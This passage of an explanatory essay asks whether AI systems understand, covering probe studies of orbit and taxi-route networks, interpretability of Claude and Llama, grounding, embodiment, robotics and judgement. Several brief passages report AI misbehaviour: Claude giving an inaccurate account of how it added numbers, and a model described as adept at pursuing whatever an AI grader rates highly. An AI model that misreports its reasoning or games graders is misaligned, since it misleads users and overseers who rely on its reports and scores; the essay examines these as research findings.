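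Liu and colleagues checked how far it had got by using a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that someone fits to a known quantity. An R² of 1 means that the probe recovers the quantity perfectly. For the position of each bin, R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that doesn't know where things are can't work out the distance *r*, let alone 1/*r*². In a simpler experiment with waves, the error in the learned map followed

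1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^(−1.15) × *V*^(1.33),

where *D* is the amount of training data and *V* the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. But small errors then build up as the network feeds its own predictions back in, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the version with bins at every dataset size they tried.

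But it still hadn't found Newton's law. It had found Kepler's. When the network could see 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it could see only two, the result was the other way round:

| Quantity | R² with 2 past positions | R² with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
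| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The mathematics suggests why. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where *r* is now the planet's position relative to the Sun and *a* is its acceleration due to the Sun's pull. Two positions supply everything in this formula except the acceleration, so the network has to work that out. Three positions are enough to fix an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so a network that sees a hundred can simply continue the curve.

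The network with Kepler's ellipses predicted better over long stretches, because a curve fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Ranking the networks by predictive accuracy in this experiment would therefore have put the deeper model second. Giving the network more past data also made it less likely to find the force, which counts against the idea that more information must lead to deeper understanding. The result depended on the network's inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it tended to assume.

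The researchers supplied that bias. They tried limiting the network's view to two positions because they already knew that Newton's mechanics needs no more. Their simulated Sun always had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also did not run the inductive bias probe, so their result shows that the network represents forces, but not that it would use them in a new task. Liu and colleagues note that the network doesn't write down an equation and that someone has to know what to probe for.

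### A street map inside a taxi network

Vafa and other colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), for which they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes looked little like the real one. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa said that the AI "just didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

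Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside one of these networks. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested, they could tell from the network's internal activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also showed that the network used this map. In 200 test scenes, they altered the activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. The network then chose the right move from the new intersection 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they substituted a random intersection.

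The network made these mistakes because it lost track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long rides far from the destination, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, so another intersection's pattern can override it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

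This applies to the network trained on random wandering. In one trained on shortest routes, researchers could reliably read off only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and the network failed every test in which they kept forcing detours. Vafa's verdict fits that network much better. The amount of training also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used deeper networks and six passes through the taxi data, because performance had generally not levelled off after the original study's single pass. In both the orbit and the taxi experiments, researchers based a conclusion about what prediction can teach on networks that improved greatly when the set-up changed.

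### What researchers find inside language models

The pregnant patient with pain in her upper abdomen comes from an experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at Anthropic described her symptoms and asked the model what other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers traced the computation, they found that the symptoms activated an internal representation of preeclampsia, which in turn activated representations of its other signs. This is evidence that the model didn't give its answer only because those words often appear near the words in the question. When the researchers suppressed the representation of preeclampsia, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit its second guess, a disorder of the bile system.

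Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort such findings into three tiers. The first is conceptual understanding, in which the model has one internal representation, or feature, for the many ways a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to photographs and to descriptions in several languages. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The second tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which the links between features match facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. The diagnosis depends on such links.

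The third tier is principled understanding, in which a compact procedure replaces a collection of separate facts. The clearest example is a small network that learned addition on a "clock", where the count starts again after a fixed number *p*. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Long afterwards, with training still running, it suddenly began to get new ones right. It had come to represent each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers became adding angles. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* the score

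score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

where each *k* is a circle turning at a different speed. Take *p* = 12. With only the slowest circle, *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, which is too close for comfort. Adding a circle with *k* = 5 raises the right answer to 2, and no other answer scores more than 1.

Larger models have similar mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann describe a group of 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 that handles ordinary sums as well as questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. This counts as understanding by Wilkenfeld's standard, since one short procedure generates many answers.

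So training on prediction can produce more than surface statistics. It doesn't follow that a model uses its best mechanism every time.

### Many mechanisms at once

When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, while another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it didn't use.

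Queloz and Beckmann call this organisation polyphonic, after music with several independent, simultaneous voices. Many mechanisms work on each question in parallel, some sound and others shallow. They can combine, as in the addition example, or compete. One language model contains a mechanism that correctly determines whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements often override it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

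Test results are harder to interpret for a language model than for a person. A person who explains a method well can usually also use it and spot mistakes in it, because one grasp of the subject supports all three abilities. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support them, so success on one question is weaker evidence of success on the next. For example, a model trained to classify film reviews did well partly by relying on which actors the reviews named, and changing a name often reversed its classification. Failure is also weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. In one test of matching brackets, amplifying a model's reliable mechanisms raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

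Queloz and Beckmann therefore describe a model's understanding by its depth (how accurate and general its sound mechanisms are) and its hold (how reliably those mechanisms control the output). Some of the recent gains in AI may have come from better hold. In one experiment they cite, researchers added a simple program to a model that had not yet been trained to reason at length. The program chose when the model should plan, check or backtrack, and this closed most of the gap with the fully trained version. That fits Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3, in which the difference came from practice rather than reading.

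People's understanding is not perfectly unified either, as Keil's bicycle riders show. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, and say only that people's abilities go together often enough for the usual inferences to work. A harder problem for their account is that someone can always explain a model's failure by saying that something else overruled a sound mechanism. That claim has content only if someone finds the mechanism, as in the taxi network. Most of the detailed findings come from models much smaller than today's best. Researchers also recognise a mechanism as sound by comparing it with what they already know about the subject, so if an AI understood something that no person did, they might not know what to look for.

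### Correct definitions, wrong examples

When asked to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o correctly answered that the first and third lines must rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" where the scheme required a rhyme, and when asked, answered that those words don't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this pattern after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

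They argue that teachers can rely on an exam, even though it covers a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If a few questions can expose every wrong idea people have about haiku, a person who answers them all correctly must understand haiku. But a machine might have wrong ideas that no person has, in which case it could pass the exam without understanding.

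Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the time, both when producing an example and when editing one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether something was an example, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means random guessing. In a separate test, models judged examples they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time and o3-mini less than 2 per cent of the time.

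The failures are real, but the comparison with people is less well supported. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they thought no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people who can define a concept misapply it. Many students can recite the definition of a dominant strategy but fail to find one. Queloz and Beckmann also object to calling the understanding an illusion, since GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme and recognised the bad rhyme, but that knowledge did not have enough control over the poem it wrote. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether GPT-4o lacked a working mechanism for writing rhymes or had one that was overridden.

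All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) suggests that a related gap has narrowed but not closed. It tested models on calculations with a hidden flaw, such as a load that would already have made the beam collapse. One older model noted the flaw in eight replies, but in five of them it still calculated a result for a state that could not exist. In both main comparisons between an older and a newer model, the newer one rejected more of the impossible problems in all five designs tested. Even so, seven models that solved nearly all of one set of problems missed 43 false premises in another, and in 25 of those cases they did not examine the premise.

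In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, until a psychologist found that it was reacting to small movements by the people asking the questions. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites such a horse as a warning and proposes studying AI with methods adapted from those psychologists use with babies and animals.

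### Can people do without the word "understanding"?

Some critics think it is a mistake to say that such systems understand anything. The linguist Emily Bender helped popularise the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without regard to meaning. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned that words like "knows" and "thinks" mislead people about systems that basically predict text.

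Queloz and Beckmann call such critics deflationists. They agree with them that a language model can be described completely in mathematical terms, but point out that the description has the same form whether the model's diagnosis is excellent or absurd. The doctor needs to tell the two apart before she acts. If she avoids the word "understanding" and says that she trusts pattern-matching only when it follows the causes of the disease, she is drawing the same distinction, with the same consequences, under another name.

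A deflationist can reply that "follows the causes of this disease" is a better description than "understands this disease" because people can test it. A doctor who hears that a model understands the disease may also expect it to explain its reasoning truthfully and notice its own mistakes. Queloz and Beckmann's own evidence, such as Claude's account of how it adds, shows that these expectations can fail. The deflationist can add that people trust a thermometer because they know how it works, without having to say that it understands heat. Queloz and Beckmann would answer that a thermometer does only one thing, while a model answers questions on any subject. A list of everything the doctor needs to know about such a system would, they would say, amount to a theory of understanding.

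The two sides could therefore agree about what a model does and still disagree about which word is safer to use with the public. The stronger deflationist claim, that these models only match surface patterns, doesn't fit the findings on preeclampsia and addition. But those findings don't address Bender's other objection, that a system that has learned only from text has no connection to the things the words stand for.

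## Does understanding require a body?

Many people say that AI can't really understand anything because it has no body. The Conversation published a typical version of this argument in February 2026. The article argues that human thinking grows out of physical experience, while language models learn patterns in text, so talk of AI surpassing human intelligence is "more hype than insight".

The idea that understanding requires a body conflates three claims. The first is that words mean something only to someone who has had contact with the things they stand for. The second is that some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, exists only as a trained ability. The third is that nobody knows what it is like to see red or be in pain without having experienced it. A doctor who presses on a pregnant patient's abdomen may draw on all three kinds of understanding. She has seen and handled livers,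 she can tell a tense muscle from a soft one by touch, and she may have had severe pain herself.

If the claim about skill is true, it limits what an AI can do until it has something to practise with. The claim about experience, if true, mainly limits what an AI can feel. Only one of the two versions of the claim about meaning predicts failures.

### Words defined by other words

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, using a rule book to answer notes in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and writes replies that could pass for a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols only by their shapes, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

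In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more characters. A person who already spoke another language might manage it, as code-breakers do, by using what they know about the world, but a person with no first language would go from definition to definition without ever learning what the characters meant.

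Harnad's own solution begins with the senses. A system first forms internal copies of what reaches its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes its name for anything with those features. The system can learn further words from descriptions. If it can recognise horses and stripes, for example, it can learn "zebra" from "horse with stripes".

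Most words can be learned without direct contact with the things they describe. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) analyses a dictionary as a network to find how many words a reader must already know to work out the rest. Harnad and colleagues later put the minimum at about 1 per cent of the dictionary.

Harnad was writing about the AI of his day, which followed explicit rules for combining symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle also directed his argument at neural networks, whereas Harnad hoped that networks would provide part of the solution by learning to recognise things. A model trained only on text is a neural network, but it lacks the sensors Harnad had in mind. In his more recent *Language writ large*, he holds that language models completely lack this kind of grounding, and suggests that they do so well anyway because of constraints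 in language itself at large scale.

Searle's argument gives less support to the case for a body than people often assume. One reply was to put the room inside a robot with cameras and microphones. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts Searle's answer that these would supply "just more Chinese", because the man inside would only get more symbols that he couldn't read. If he is right, a body wouldn't help. Searle also assumes that the room gives perfect answers, so his argument can't show that a system without understanding would do anything badly. On an ability-based account of understanding such as Hills's, the room as a whole might well understand Chinese. This is close to the "systems reply", which *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) lists among the most common objections to Searle.

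### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a story in 2020 that predicts a failure of learning from text alone. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and write to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. Small talk goes well, because it resembles earlier small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who has only a few sticks and asks how to use them in defence. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out any useful advice.

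Bender and Koller put a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice about bears. They were also trained on far more text than the octopus overheard, including textbooks on how levers work and accounts by people who met bears. This suggests that the octopus failed partly because it had so little to learn from.

A defender can reply that the model is only passing on advice from people who knew what bears are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what the speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. By that definition, text alone can't contain meaning, and no amount of good advice would show that a model had learned it. But this version of the claim no longer predicts that the model will fail at anything. Bender and Koller do say that a system trained only on text would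 fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but each test that models pass leaves fewer candidates for it.

### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the principle behind these arguments. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or even mental images. Such a being could apparently judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that if something seems conceivable, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a specific reason not to.

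Chalmers then looks for such a reason. Psychologists have good evidence that some human concepts, such as "red", depend on the senses, but much weaker evidence that all do, including "two". He finds the same pattern with the body and with action, where some thought depends on them but few findings suggest that all thought must. Someone who doubts that we can learn what is possible from what we can imagine will not be persuaded, especially since nobody knows exactly what thinking consists of. Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview. He also thinks that a human born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think, and he doesn't argue that any existing AI thinks.

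A pure thinker that could also read and write would get much further. From sentences such as "Obama was US president from January 2009", it could come to think about Obama himself, because the name reached it through a chain of people, some of whom had met him. Most people who read about Obama rely on such a chain too. Chalmers thinks this thinker would still have only a partial grasp of "red", much as someone may use a technical term correctly by relying on experts, and wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. He leaves open whether it could fully grasp space.

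The chain also explains how text can contain information about the senses. The people who write it have bodies, and they write that orange is close to red, that lemons make the mouth pucker, and that wet stone is slippery. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and others in which models trained on text about colours arranged them in nearly the same pattern as models that had also learned from images. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick proposes such comparisons as the way to settle the question. If researchers can't measure a difference between a model with sensory grounding and one without, they have little basis for saying that grounding matters for the task.

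### What people blind from birth know about appearance

People who have never seen offer another test of how much language can convey. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour.

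That was surprising, because colour was also what sighted people found easiest to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded from the pattern of errors that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and are shaped rather like birds, but it is much harder to infer that an animal is brown. Sighted people may also leave out obvious colours, since they write "black sheep" more often than "white sheep".

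Other differences are small but consistent. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people differed more over how similar two birds are than over how similar two places are. It notes that experts on living things also rely less on looks than other sighted people do, and more on behaviour and ecology, so seeing is not the only way to know birds well.

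Blind people can also reason about colour in new cases. In a follow-up study reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, participants heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and estimated how likely another one was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers. Both groups grasped equally well why some kinds of thing have a typical colour and others don't, which is closer to understanding than just knowing that bananas are yellow.

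These results show that people can understand a great deal about the visual world without seeing it, but not that they could do so without a body, because all the blind participants could touch, hear and move.

### How closely language models match human ratings

Language models allow a more extreme test. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with people's. Thousands of people had already rated such words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant or concrete a word is, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions but asked how strongly human beings experience each thing, because the models had generated objections that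 they had no body.

People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so Xu and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
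| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The models did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because people seldom describe their movements in words, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that people associate most closely with vision. The strength of this association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Images therefore probably helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text alone, did about as well as GPT-4. Chalmers likewise reports that the versions of GPT-4 with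 and without images did almost equally well on written exams.

The models in the table date from 2023. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model that can take in images, still did badly when asked for such ratings. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's own ratings, no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on human ratings of about 2,400 words. They compared how the model and people placed words relative to one another, for example whether both put "pasta" nearer to "noodles" than to "roses". On this measure, the match with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect.

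The model had gained no new senses, so people's ratings were enough to close most of the gap. It had also learned more than a list of answers, because a version trained on Dutch ratings improved on English words, and one trained only on sensory ratings improved somewhat on movement ratings. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead, its ratings hardly improved. Training on ratings may therefore have partly taught the model how people fill in this kind of questionnaire.

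In a more recent comparison, *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and word associations. The models gave more word associations than people do and mentioned feelings less often. The correlation between the best model's answers and people's was 0.37, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

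When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words directly on scales such as emotion, colour and touch, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. So the models had much of the information but didn't use it unprompted. Queloz and Beckmann would call this a lack of hold rather than depth. The experiment shows that models' associations differ from people's, but it doesn't show that models understand less. A model that first thinks of "court" when it reads "justice", where a person thinks of feeling cheated, may still answer a legal question equally well.

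### Knowing more than one can tell

"We can know more than we can tell", the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966. He called this tacit knowledge, and his favourite example was the bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn holds the bicycle up. For a lean of angle *θ* at speed *v*, the radius of the turn that balances the bicycle is roughly

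*r* = *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, this is about 29 metres, and at half that speed it is about 7. Riders obey this rule without knowing it, and someone who memorised it would still fall off.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI on similar grounds in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that experts don't apply rules. A beginning driver may change gear at a set speed, but an experienced one responds to the feel of the car and the road, relying on bodily habits that nobody has written down. Dreyfus concluded that programs working from written rules could never become experts.

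This was a good objection to the programs of the time, which relied on written rules. It applies less well to neural networks, whose weights also hold knowledge that no one has put into words. AlphaZero, for example, evaluates chess positions in ways that neither it nor its makers could write out as rules. Tacit knowledge is hard to get from reading, but a machine can acquire it through practice, and a robot body or a good simulation may be enough for that. Dreyfus's argument therefore applies to AI that only reads, which could describe how an abdomen should feel but couldn't examine one.

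Training on text may still help a machine learn to control a body. Chalmers cites experiments in which a text-trained model could do this after only brief further training. He infers that in these systems, knowing facts about an action and knowing how to do it are closer than they seem to be in people.

### Counting the bytes a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks that text is far too small a source for learning about the physical world. In 2024 he pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and he took each fibre to carry ten bytes a second:

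16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

He said a large language model had been trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child had therefore taken in about 50 times as much data (58 times on these figures).

The multiplication is right, but the result depends heavily on the guess about how much data each fibre carries. In later talks LeCun assumed one byte a second per fibre, which gives the child 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He also updated his figure for the model's training text to 3 × 10¹³ tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which makes the two amounts almost equal. The lower figure for the fibres is probably better, since neuroscientists estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second, or about 2.5 million bytes a second for both eyes.

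The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees at any moment is the same as what she saw a moment before. By Finzi and colleagues' measure, text has more learnable structure than an equally large collection of photographs. A child born blind receives none of the visual data LeCun counts, but still learns to talk and reason.

LeCun doesn't conclude that AI can never understand the physical world. He wants developers to train it on video and action. Video is plentiful, since people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube in about half an hour. But the child can also intervene, as when she pushes a cup off the table to see what happens, and intervening can settle questions that watching leaves open.

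### What robots can do

Meta tested LeCun's approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times what a four-year-old has seen. It doesn't predict every pixel of what comes next. It predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can leave out details such as the exact movement of leaves. The researchers then trained it on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, so that it also learned what a given movement would change. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal and imagines the results of many possible sequences of movements. It picks the sequence

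*a*\* = the *a* that minimises |predicted state(*s*, *a*) − goal state|,

where *s* is the current state, makes the first movement, looks again and repeats. In laboratories it had never seen, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. Most toddlers could do better, though the system needed very little practice with an arm.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, builds its robot-control models from a model already trained on text and images from the web. In 2025 it trained one called π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly a hundred homes, along with much other data. A robot using π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though it often made mistakes. Later that year, the company let a newer model learn from its own attempts. On the hardest tasks, such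 as making espresso, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures.

Long household jobs remained difficult. A contest at the end of 2025 tested programs on 50 of them in a realistic simulation, where a two-armed robot had to find its way around a house, open cupboards and handle many objects. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The winning program scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished jobs.

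Factories are easier for robots because the work is repetitive. Figure, another robotics company, reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, but this was a single task that hardly varied.

These measurements are from 2025, and robots have probably improved since. They fit the claim about skill, because systems that had learned a great deal from text and video still needed practice with a body and were much worse at housework than at mathematics. But they don't show that only a human body will do. The robots improved with practice and have had very little of it, since four hundred hours is less time than a small child is awake in two months.

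### Mary and the colour red

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist named Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. There she has learned every physical fact about colour, including everything that happens in the brain of someone who sees red. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew every physical fact, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

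David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains an ability but learns no new fact. She can now imagine, remember and recognise red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill that no book contains. Critics object that she also seems to discover that this is what other people were seeing all along. Others say that she learns an old fact in a new way. Jackson later gave up his argument.

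For AI, what Mary can do after seeing the tomato that she couldn't do before matters more than which of them is right. She can pick out red things by sight, but a machine with a camera can do that too, whether or not it experiences anything. Chalmers argues that if she were an ideal reasoner, she might answer questions faster, but it is not clear that she could answer any new ones, since she could already have worked out the answers from what she knew in the room.

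No real reasoner is ideal, and knowledge from one source doesn't always transfer immediately to another. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who gained sight after having almost none. They could tell objects apart by eye, but at first couldn't say which one matched an object they knew by touch. The researchers who tested them found that this ability developed quickly.

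Whether an AI could experience colour is a separate question. Software can rewrite an image file as text, and a language model can process the two in much the same way. Chalmers finds it odd that such a small difference in format should decide whether a model has sensory experience. It may be that neither a model that takes images nor one that reads them as text can have it, that both can, or that the different roles of text and images inside the system make the difference. He leans slightly towards the view that both can.

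A doctor who has had the same pain as her patient may recognise it from a clumsy description sooner than a colleague who has only read about it. But the colleague could also learn to recognise it from enough such descriptions by patients who were later diagnosed.

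## Can good judgement be learned from data?

A doctor may know everything on record about preeclampsia and have years of practice examining patients, and still make a bad decision about when to deliver the baby. In *Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished the judgement she needs for that decision from "reckoning", the calculating rationality of computers. Smith thought that neural networks have only reckoning, as the older rule-based programs did. The University of Toronto summarises his view of judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

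### What Smith thinks judgement requires

Smith thinks that a system with judgement must do more than decide well. It must also be committed to the world itself, and not only to its own picture of the world. He drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, who said the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Suppose a monitor shows a blood pressure of 162 over 98. A program that only reckons calculates with the two numbers. A doctor cares about the patient the numbers describe, so if the cuff is the wrong size, she doubts the reading and measures again. If she has ruled out danger and the patient then has a seizure, she has to give up the diagnosis, because she is also answerable to the world.

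An observer can't see commitment directly, but it should affect what a system does when its picture no longer matches the world. One could give the system a faulty reading and see whether it raises a doubt. Or one could reward it for a score that no longer measures what people want, and see whether it pursues the score or what people want. On the impossible engineering problems described earlier, newer models questioned more of the false premises than older ones did, but still accepted many. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles greatly to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

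Passing such tests would not prove that a system has judgement in Smith's sense. Developers could train a model to question odd readings, and Smith could say that it was still reckoning. But if a system passed every test anyone could think of, we could no longer use its lack of commitment to predict bad decisions. That lack might still matter for responsibility, since a hospital can discipline a doctor and she can regret what she did.

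*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) makes a related criticism of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the book in which Smith set out this view, calling his conception of judgement highly idealised. That conception may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but it doesn't make clear when people should use AI and when they shouldn't. Many human decisions also fall short of this standard. A tired doctor who follows a checklist while thinking mostly about sleep may still save the patient.

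### Judgement as a trained skill

The opposing view is that judgement is a skill people learn by deciding many cases and finding out what happened. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, but in 2009 they agreed that it can be trusted only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters mostly don't.

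Neither condition requires commitment or being human. Caring about the outcome helps people learn because those who care go back and check whether they were right. In a neural network, the training procedure corrects errors whether or not the network cares. If this view is right, a machine trained on enough cases with good enough feedback should acquire judgement as it acquires other skills.

Companies that build AI forecasters already work roughly this way. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), they give a system only the data available before some past event and record its forecast. Then they change its instructions or its information and ask the same question again, which human forecasters can't do because they can't forget the outcome.

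This works because somebody recorded the news beforehand and the result afterwards. For many other decisions, there may be no such record.

### Writing about a task and doing it

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks. He disputes the expectation that superintelligence in every field will quickly follow once AI can do AI research by itself. He thinks AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that the written record mostly contains descriptions, commentary and advice, and seldom the steps of doing a task. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have left online is the work itself. There is no comparable archive for negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company.

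Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy advice. He says Claude writes persuasively about Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Its training rewarded advice that looks good, which is easier to produce than a strategy that wins.

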